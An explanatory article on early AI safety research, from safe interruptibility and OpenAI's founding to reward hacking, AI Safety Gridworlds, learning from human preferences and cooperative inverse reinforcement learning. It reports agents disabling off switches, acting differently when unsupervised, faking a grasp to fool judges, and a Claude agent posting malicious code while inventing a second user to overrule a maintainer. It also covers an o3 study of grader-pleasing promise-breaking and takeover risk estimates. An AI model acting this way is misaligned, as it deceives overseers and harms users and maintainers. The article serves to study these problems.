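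Orseau and Armstrong also extended the result to a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim, which they attributed to Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. It shows that an agent can be both highly intelligent and tolerant of interruption, but not that the agents people actually build will be. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning methods could be adapted to tolerate interruption, including those that search directly for a good policy. They also assumed a correct reward function, which the AI risk thinkers doubted anyone could write.

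An agent that never expects an interruption can't prepare for one. If engineers shut a robot down every night at 2 am, they would like it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions like this might require a completely different solution.

Still, the paper turned a worry from the risk institutes into a property of algorithms that machine learning researchers already used, so others could build on it quickly. Within a year, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had extended the problem to several agents that learn side by side.

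### A laboratory to rival Google

OpenAI began with an email that Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and by OpenAI.

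In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. By November Altman was planning bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought a planned figure of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

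OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit. Two of its founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had attended the San Juan conference that January. Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research. The conference may have helped to bring them together, but the published emails between Altman and Musk from that year mention only Google and DeepMind, not the conference. John Schulman, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was also on the founding team.

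### Did OpenAI speed up a race?

OpenAI's critics argue that a second rich laboratory with the same ambition as DeepMind pushed both to hurry, leaving less time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. They can point to plenty in the emails. DeepMind tried to win back OpenAI's recruits with counter-offers, and OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 the day after it launched. In February 2016 Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later he warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

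On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, also warned Musk by email that giving AI research away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The message linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever answered within an hour of receiving it. He summarised the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, the argument went, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but wrote that sharing the science was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment.

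This was a reasonable answer about publishing, but it did nothing to meet the charge about speed. A secretive laboratory can race too.

OpenAI's founders based their case on who would control the technology. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Brockman planned to tell Wired in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers.

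Altman's premise that nobody could stop AI is weaker support for founding OpenAI than it looks, because even if AI will arrive whatever anyone does, it may still matter a great deal whether it arrives ten years earlier. The rest of the disagreement depends on which danger is greater. A rival offers some protection if the main risk is that one company uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. But if the main risk is that nobody can make the AI obedient, a rival mostly adds another chance to get it wrong and a reason to skip safety checks.

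Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2016, believed that the laboratories could avoid the worst of this. Wiblin reported that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind to share safety research and to keep either from rushing out technology before showing it was safe. But researchers on good terms can't guarantee what their funders will do, and Musk had said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The emails are good evidence that the founders thought they were in a race, but it is hard to judge from them how much faster AI advanced as a result, since Google and Facebook were already spending heavily and OpenAI was small.

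The lawsuit that made many of these emails public did not settle the question. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control, and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and profiting from it. They denied this, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor of Musk's AI company. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

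The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether founding it had made AI more dangerous. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had defended its restructuring as necessary for the expensive race against Google DeepMind.

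### Two people out of 55

OpenAI had no separate safety team at first, though safety may have been a first-class requirement. Amodei arrived from Google Brain around July 2016, weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. When OpenAI announced his arrival, it listed the paper among his credentials, along with a speech recogniser with near-human performance on many tasks. He told Wiblin that he had chosen OpenAI because it had talented researchers and he could think about safety there in the context of ongoing AI research.

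Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei's co-author, followed him to OpenAI in 2017. In July of that year, the two of them were the whole safety team at a laboratory of about 55 people, and a third member was due in a few weeks. Amodei also spent some time on general AI research, to stay up to date, and on how AI laboratories might cooperate with each other and with policymakers. He said that colleagues broadly supported safety work but disagreed about how much anyone could usefully do so early.

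OpenAI's best-known early example of a safety problem came from Universe, software that let agents play thousands of ordinary computer games. Amodei saw it as a place to study accidents. Researchers could, for instance, train an agent on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, written by Amodei and Jack Clark and published on 21 December 2016, describes an agent trained to maximise its score in an unmodified boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without needing to finish the course, even though it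 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

Reward hacking was already known, and CoastRunners was a single game. But its designers had written the score for human players, who wanted to win the race anyway, and nobody had designed the game to make an agent fail. The agent's behavior was also easy to film, so people who would never read about a theoretical delusion box could watch a burning boat go round in circles.

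DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure with a theorem about "shaping" rewards, the extra points that designers give an agent for progress towards a goal. These can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular form:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ is a measure of progress, such as the distance covered along the course, and $F$ is the bonus for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. If $\gamma$ is 1, a boat that goes from 100 metres to 130 metres gains 30 points and loses them again if it returns to 100 metres, so a full circle adds nothing to its score. In CoastRunners the agent kept its points when it turned back, so it could raise its score by circling.

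This repair works only if the designer can write down a good measure of progress, which is easy for a race but hard for most other things people want. Amodei and Clark suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it would learn that racers usually try to finish. They warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

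OpenAI had begun to set Universe aside by July 2017. Universe connected agents to games through a remote screen, which caused delays that made learning unreliable. Amodei described it as a little ahead of its time and said OpenAI was working on a replacement.

### Nine small worlds

DeepMind's team built its own, much smaller test bed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published nine simple games, each on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. The eight researchers, all at DeepMind, included Legg, Orseau, Krakovna and Ortega. They hoped the games would help safety research as shared collections of photographs and Atari games had helped other parts of machine learning. They argued that an agent that misbehaves on a small grid is unlikely to behave well anywhere more complicated.

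In most of the games the agent moves one square at a time, loses a point per step and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Each game also has a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. In five of the games the reward differs from this second score, as it would if a designer had left something out. In the other four the two are identical, but something makes the reward hard to earn safely or reliably.

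In the side-effects game, the route with the higher reward has the lower performance score. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where nobody can move it back, or take two extra steps and push it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, gives the totals. The direct route earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35, because of a hidden 10-point penalty for pushing the box into the corner. The detour scores 43 on both. An agent that sees only the reward will take the direct route because it earns two more points.

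Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on each game. Rainbow was an improved version of DeepMind's Atari system. A2C adjusts its policy directly and, like Sarsa, learns from its actual behaviour.

| Game | The difficulty | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | A square halts the agent half the time; a button disables it | A2C pressed the button, Rainbow did not |
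| Side effects | The quickest route traps a box | Both trapped it |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only under supervision | Both took it when unsupervised |
| Boat race | Crossing an arrow earns points, even repeatedly | Both went back and forth over one arrow |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Whisky and gold | Whisky earns 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; A2C was not tested |
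| Lava world | The lava shifts by one square after training | Both failed, some running straight into it |
| Friend or foe | A helper or an opponent hides the reward | A2C did well; Rainbow eventually lost to the opponent |
| Island | The agent must never touch the water, even while learning | Both reached the goal, after falling in over 100 times |

The off-switch result matched the earlier theory. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers made sure it learned from the action it was forced to take rather than the one it had selected.

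The whisky game showed that the property that makes a Q-learning agent tolerate interruptions also makes it ignore its own future mistakes. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available, whether or not the agent will manage to take it. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random nine times in ten, but the best plan is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning values the whisky as five extra points with no drawback. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow the Sarsa rule instead, it learned to avoid the whisky.

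The absent-supervisor game, which DeepMind developed with Max Harms and others at MIRI, revisited Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. Leike and colleagues cited Bostrom's term for this, the "treacherous turn", and compared the problem to diesel cars that cut their emissions when they detected a test. The game is a very mild version of the problem, because the agent doesn't plan to deceive anyone and the researchers tell it whether the supervisor is there. But it gave machine learning researchers a way to measure whether supervision changes an agent's behaviour.

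The five games with hidden scores are arguably unfair, since no agent can obey a rule it hasn't been given. Leike and colleagues agreed that the failures were to be expected and said they were not the agents' fault. The results are therefore more a demonstration than a discovery of what happens when an agent follows its reward to the letter. The same problem arises when a real designer forgets to include something in the reward. The failures in the lava and island games are more informative about the agents themselves, because there the reward did count the harm.

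Leike and colleagues nevertheless thought the hidden-score problems deserved higher priority. An agent has a reason to become more robust, since it earns more reward that way, but no reason to correct a mistake in the reward. This is a good argument, but the agent may learn too late. A robot may learn to stay out of the sea only after its owner has paid to replace it a hundred times.

A good result on these games would also prove little by itself, because a programmer could look up the hidden scores and write an agent to suit them. Leike and colleagues wanted general methods, such as giving the agent a preference for actions it can undo. Researchers still use the games as a quick check. For example, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies several of them to agents built on language models.

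The remedy Leike and colleagues discussed most was to let the agent learn its reward function from people. If someone taught it that disabling an off switch is bad, it might leave the button alone even in a warehouse it had never seen. They warned that this approach could still fail because of the tomato bucket, and that it needed far more human feedback than was practical for large problems. They had some experience to judge by, because Leike, Martic and Legg had tried the idea that summer in a joint experiment with Amodei and Christiano at OpenAI.

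## What did the two teams' first joint experiment show?

In June 2017 the safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their first joint experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They tested whether people could teach an agent a goal by choosing between short video clips of its behaviour, without writing an objective function. They found that this often worked, with five hours of human labour or less. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown did the research at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind.

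A person could not score everything a deep reinforcement learning agent did, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict the person's judgements and used its predictions to score the agent. This was one way to address the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called scalable oversight.

### Learning a score from choices

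The method has four steps:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulation.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or answer "can't tell".
3. The second network, the reward model, adjusts its numbers to fit all the choices so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions in place of a score.

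These steps run at the same time. As the agent improves, the person sees its newer behaviour, and the reward model learns to score that too.

The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip. Let $R_1$ be the sum of these numbers for clip 1 and $R_2$ the sum for clip 2. The model then predicts the person's choice:

$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1) + \exp(R_2)}$$

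Suppose $R_1 = 2$ and $R_2 = 1$. Then $\exp(2)$ is about 7.39 and $\exp(1)$ is about 2.72, so the model gives clip 1 a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer.

| The person's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | −ln 0.73 = 0.31 |
| Clip 2 is better | −ln 0.27 = 1.31 |
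| Tie | Half of each: 0.81 |
| Can't tell | None; the researchers discard the comparison |

If the person picks clip 2, training lowers the model's score for clip 1 and raises its score for clip 2. If the person picks clip 1, training does the opposite, but only about a third as strongly, because the model had already assigned that choice a higher probability. If the person calls a tie, training moves the two scores closer together.

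A single choice can't show which moment made a clip better, but over hundreds of comparisons, the moments that keep appearing in preferred clips get higher numbers. Only the difference between the two clips' totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

People sometimes press the wrong key. If the model scored one clip 10 points above the other and the person chose the worse one by accident, the loss would be about 10, and that one mistake could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model then never gives either clip less than a 5% chance of being chosen, which limits the loss to about 3.

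They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices, and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They hoped to save labour by asking about the least certain cases, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Robots and Atari games

To measure success, the researchers needed tasks with a score they could hide from the agent. They chose eight simulated robot tasks and the seven Atari games DeepMind had used in 2013. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped signalling to the agent when a game ended or a robot fell over, because that would have revealed something about the goal.

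Contractors did most of the judging. They read a short description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average. The researchers also ran the experiments with a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. As a benchmark, they trained ordinary agents directly on the true score.

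On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of the ordinary ones, although the learning was less steady. Depending on the task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than the ordinary ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this may be because the reward model rewards whatever usually comes before a high score, which gives the agent useful feedback earlier.

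The Atari games were harder, and each needed 5,500 human comparisons.

| Game | Compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The simulated judge matched it or came close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | The simulated judge came close in the end, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The simulated judge came close in the end; with human judges the agent never beat the first level |
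| Space Invaders, Breakout | The simulated judge produced large improvements but never caught up |
| Enduro | Human judges did better |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, but an agent that starts out driving at random hardly ever does, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to build on. In Qbert, by contrast, short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

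Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) judged the method more harshly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that it "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. That slightly overstates the failure in Breakout, where the agent reached 20 points with the simulated judge, or 50 with enough comparisons.

The comparison between human and simulated judges is rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also served as the human judge for two of the robot tasks.

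The contractors were also following instructions rather than expressing their own preferences. The researchers told them, for example, that the centre of a one-legged robot called Hopper should above all move to the right. The researchers already knew what they wanted and used the contractors to pass it on. The results therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal to an agent, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when people disagree or don't know what they want.

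### The backflip

The researchers then tried behaviours for which no score existed. The best known is a backflip by the Hopper robot, which learned to flip, land upright and repeat the move. Training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray compared this with the usual approach. They spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and arrived at roughly this:

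$$\text{reward} = \text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v)$$

Here $h$ is the robot's height, $p$ measures how hard its joints are working, and $v$ is its backward speed. A robot trained on this formula did a backflip, but a much less elegant one. Probably no one would know in advance to give height a weight of 0.3, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

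The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but faltered when the scenery changed. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves. They had no true score to check the results against, so the evidence of success is that the videos look right.

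### When looking right was not enough

The method's main weakness was that it rewarded whatever looked right to the person judging the clips. In another test, OpenAI's researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The judge approved, the reward model learned to score this pose highly, and the agent kept doing it.

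Amodei and his co-authors had predicted a failure of this kind a year earlier, when they wrote that people can reward a cleaning robot only for what its camera shows. Training reinforced a pose that happened to earn approval, and the hand had no plan to deceive anyone. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the judges could see depth. They could do this because they had noticed the failure, which is easy when the question is whether a hand is touching a ball. No similar fix is available to a judge who can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

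The second failure appeared when people stopped giving feedback early. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early play sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to endless rallies. The agent had reached situations that no person had judged, and the reward model scored them too highly. Because the agent is trained to get high scores from the reward model, it tends to end up in situations where those scores are mistakenly high.

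Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training. This advice is practical for a game that takes a day to learn, but it helps less with a system that keeps facing new situations after its training ends, a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called distributional shift.

### An idea about approval, tested with ordinary tools

The experiment drew partly on Christiano's earlier writing. Before joining OpenAI, he had argued on his blog for agents that take the action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. His 2015 FLI grant was for a similar idea, a system that predicts what its operator would have decided. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that Christiano was probably among the people who had done most to promote clear thinking about safety and connect it to current AI.

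The experiment supported the assumption that a network can learn to predict a person's judgement from a sample of less than 1% of what the agent does. But it left out a safeguard in Christiano's proposal. In that proposal, the overseer approves or disapproves of each action, so the agent has no reason to pursue a long plan that the overseer would reject. The 2017 agents still tried to maximize predicted reward over time, by any means they could find.

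Russell's proposals were also an influence. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. One reason they preferred comparisons to the more usual demonstrations was that a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

Nearly everything else came from machine learning, including a long line of research on learning from ratings and rankings. Some of the closest earlier studies had used much simpler tasks, with features that researchers picked by hand. The formula for predicting choices comes from a 1952 statistics paper. The team trained the agents with two standard algorithms, A2C for Atari and trust region policy optimization for the robots. John Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was the lead author of the paper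 that introduced trust region policy optimization. The Atari emulator, the physics simulator and the software connecting them to the agents already existed.

Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, at a cost of about $25. Five hours of labour at the American minimum wage added about $36, so repeating one of the Atari experiments would cost around $60. They also pointed out that once labour costs about as much as computing, there is less to gain from further reducing the number of comparisons.

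### From clips to chatbots

Companies now train chatbots with the same basic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to a question instead of two video clips, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. The method suits chatbots because, as with the backflip, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents first imitated human players and then improved through comparisons. Chatbot developers later used a similar order, training first on answers that people had written. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019 and used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI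 safety official to its board*.

### High scores and real help

Christiano has since become one of the most prominent critics of relying on such training. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and published a statement about the risks. According to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he wrote that reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as possible. In theory, this could lead them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that go along with reward but differ from what people want. He thought recent incidents had shown that the risk was not just theoretical.

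He repeated the warning in Toronto that November, in a lecture series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that he told the audience AI was quite likely to take over by the end of 2029. Field also reports that both men regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives a model a reason to score well rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in its way, it invented a second user to argue that the code was acceptable.

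A dramatic incident can't show what a model optimizes for, since a model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for being helpful will usually behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

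Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which they broke it.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both columns, the late version did more of what it believed the grader wanted, whatever it believed about OpenAI's leadership. It was also more honest than the earlier version when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so a developer who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had improved it. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Amodei in 2013, arguing that programmers know only that a system's behaviour has worked so far.

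The invented documents were important because, if the researchers had described the grader in the task, the model might have recognised a test and done what the testers seemed to want. Christiano raised the same difficulty in Toronto, where he said that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

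The o3 results are evidence about reinforcement learning in general more than about the 2017 method. The training run was meant to improve capabilities, and the graders in the study are automated processes, not people comparing answers. The versions in the table also had no safety training, so they may behave worse than the public o3. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove the problem. A model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards earns full reward in every new situation, so training doesn't correct this behavior.

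Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The 2017 robot hand did not represent its grader, and white lines were enough to stop it. A reward-seeking model could work out what the lines were for and look for another way to earn approval.

Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. For superintelligence, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In Toronto he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. These figures are his personal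 judgement. The o3 experiment can't confirm them, because a model that breaks a promise to please its grader is still far from being able to overthrow a government.

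## How fast did engagement grow after machine learning researchers joined?

The San Juan conference ended on 5 January 2015. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared about 17 months later, and the first joint experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind about 12 months after that. The table groups the main events by kind of engagement and shows how long after the conference each occurred. Several of the dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

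| Date | Event | Engagement | Time since San Juan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | FLI publishes the open letter | Signing | 6 days |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces 37 grants | Taking a grant | 6 months |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI opens without a safety team | None yet | 11 months |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems", "Safely Interruptible Agents" and a paper from Russell's group | Publishing | 17 months |
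| July 2016 | Amodei joins OpenAI | Full-time post | 18 months |
| 29 August 2016 | Russell launches a centre at Berkeley | Taking a grant | 20 months |
| November 2016 | The press reports three safety hires at DeepMind | Full-time posts | 22 months |
| January 2017 | FLI holds the Asilomar conference | Signing | 24 months |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the preference experiment | Publishing | 29 months |
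| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives $2.4 million to Bengio's institute in Montreal | Taking a grant | 30 months |
| November 2017 | DeepMind publishes "AI Safety Gridworlds" | Publishing | 34 months |

Signatures came within days and grants within six months. The best-known papers took almost a year and a half to appear, and the new full-time posts took up to two years. The numbers also fell in that order, from thousands of signatures to 37 grants to a handful of jobs.

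Much of this delay came from the time each step takes. FLI needed nearly six months to invite, review and choose proposals, and didn't pay the winners until September. Someone who wants a safety job has to leave another job or finish a doctorate first, and a laboratory has to want to hire them.

The intervals also depend on the starting date. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces in October 2013, 32 months before they published "Concrete Problems". Russell's centre opened ten weeks after that paper, so growth looks very fast when counted from its publication. But the paper is very unlikely to have prompted the centre, because Open Philanthropy had already discussed funding Russell's work several times.

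### People, papers and money

Nobody regularly counted AI safety researchers in these years. Seb Farquhar made the best estimates of spending, and of staff at the end of 2016, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The other figures below come from MIRI and FLI, and definitions differ between sources.

| Measure | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
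| Spending | $1.75 million | $3.28 million | $6.56 million | Organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence |
| Researchers | Fewer than 5 | No figure | 10 to 14 | 2014: anyone full-time on alignment. 2016: full-time equivalents at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain |
| Papers | 14 | No figure | 43 by April 2017 | 2014: MIRI's technical papers and reports. 2017: peer-reviewed papers by FLI's grantees |

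Farquhar also forecast $10.5 million for 2017, but called his figures for that year a very loose guess. He counted money in the year the work took place, not the year a funder announced it. He left out mainstream research on subjects such as verification, even if it might turn out to help.

His figures for companies are the roughest. He estimated from conversations how much time their researchers spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. A researcher who moved from a poorly paid non-profit job to OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the total while doing the same work. Several key researchers made such moves, so spending grew faster than the amount of research.

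MIRI accounts for about half of the growth in researchers, having gone from three full-time technical researchers in the spring of 2014 to seven at the end of 2016. DeepMind had three or four, most of whom had just arrived. Two years after San Juan, the three machine learning laboratories together had the equivalent of three to seven full-time safety researchers.

Farquhar also counted more than 50 organisations with some kind of safety programme in 2016, whereas in 2014 MIRI and FHI had done almost all the work. Most of the programmes were very small. MIRI spent $1.75 million, but the others spent less than $100,000 each on average.

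### A centre at Berkeley

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence received a much larger grant. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, while many of FLI's projects had received about $60,000 a year. Russell's collaborators included the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and Selman.

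Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would help researchers discover the subject and build careers in it. It knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Russell who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Still, it gave only a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

The centre's best-known early idea is slightly older than the centre. Russell had sketched a cooperative form of inverse reinforcement learning in San Juan, and in June 2016 his group published a formal version. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game between a person, H, and a robot, R:

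$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations that can arise, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation after both have acted. The reward function $R$ depends on the situation, both actions and $\theta$, which describes what the person values and is drawn from the set $\Theta$. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting situation and of each $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

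In this game, unlike an ordinary one, both players receive the same reward and only the person knows $\theta$. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to make it clear.

This can change what the person should do. Suppose a gardener values a tulip at 11 points and a daffodil at 10. She plants two bulbs while the robot watches, and then the robot plants the rest of the bed, which has room for 40 bulbs of one kind or 25 of each.

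| The gardener plants | Her points | The robot plants | Its points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tulips | 22 | 40 tulips | 440 | 462 |
| One of each | 21 | 25 of each | 525 | 546 |

If she plants what she likes best, the robot may conclude that she strongly prefers tulips. If she gives up one point to show that she likes both, the garden ends up 84 points better. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this, because it assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from them.

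The best strategy was hard to compute because the person's part of a plan has to specify an action for every $\theta$ they might have. With five possible actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations to consider at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows $\theta$. They also dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their larger test problems, the simulated person did teach the robot, and the robot got more reward by treating the person's actions as lessons.

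### From San Juan to Asilomar

FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, after a two-day workshop for its grant winners. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 157 participants, roughly twice as many as in San Juan.

| | San Juan, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions devoted to technical safety research | None | Three in the workshop, with 18 talks by grant winners |
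| Bengio, LeCun and Ng | On neither list of participants | All three spoke on panels |
| Authors of "Concrete Problems" present | Two of six | Three of six |

The workshop's three technical sessions covered teaching values to machines, verification and safe self-modification, and control under uncertainty. Russell had been almost alone in presenting such work in San Juan, but now several people had competing answers to the same question.

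One such question was what a system should do with data unlike anything in its training. Krakovna (2017) summarised four answers in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*. Liang argued that good predictions are possible without assuming where the new data come from. Dietterich wanted a second algorithm to detect when the first is extrapolating. Fuxin Li wanted systems never to extrapolate, and to test each input for signs that it is abnormal or designed by an attacker. Brian Ziebart proposed preparing for the worst case that still fits earlier observations.

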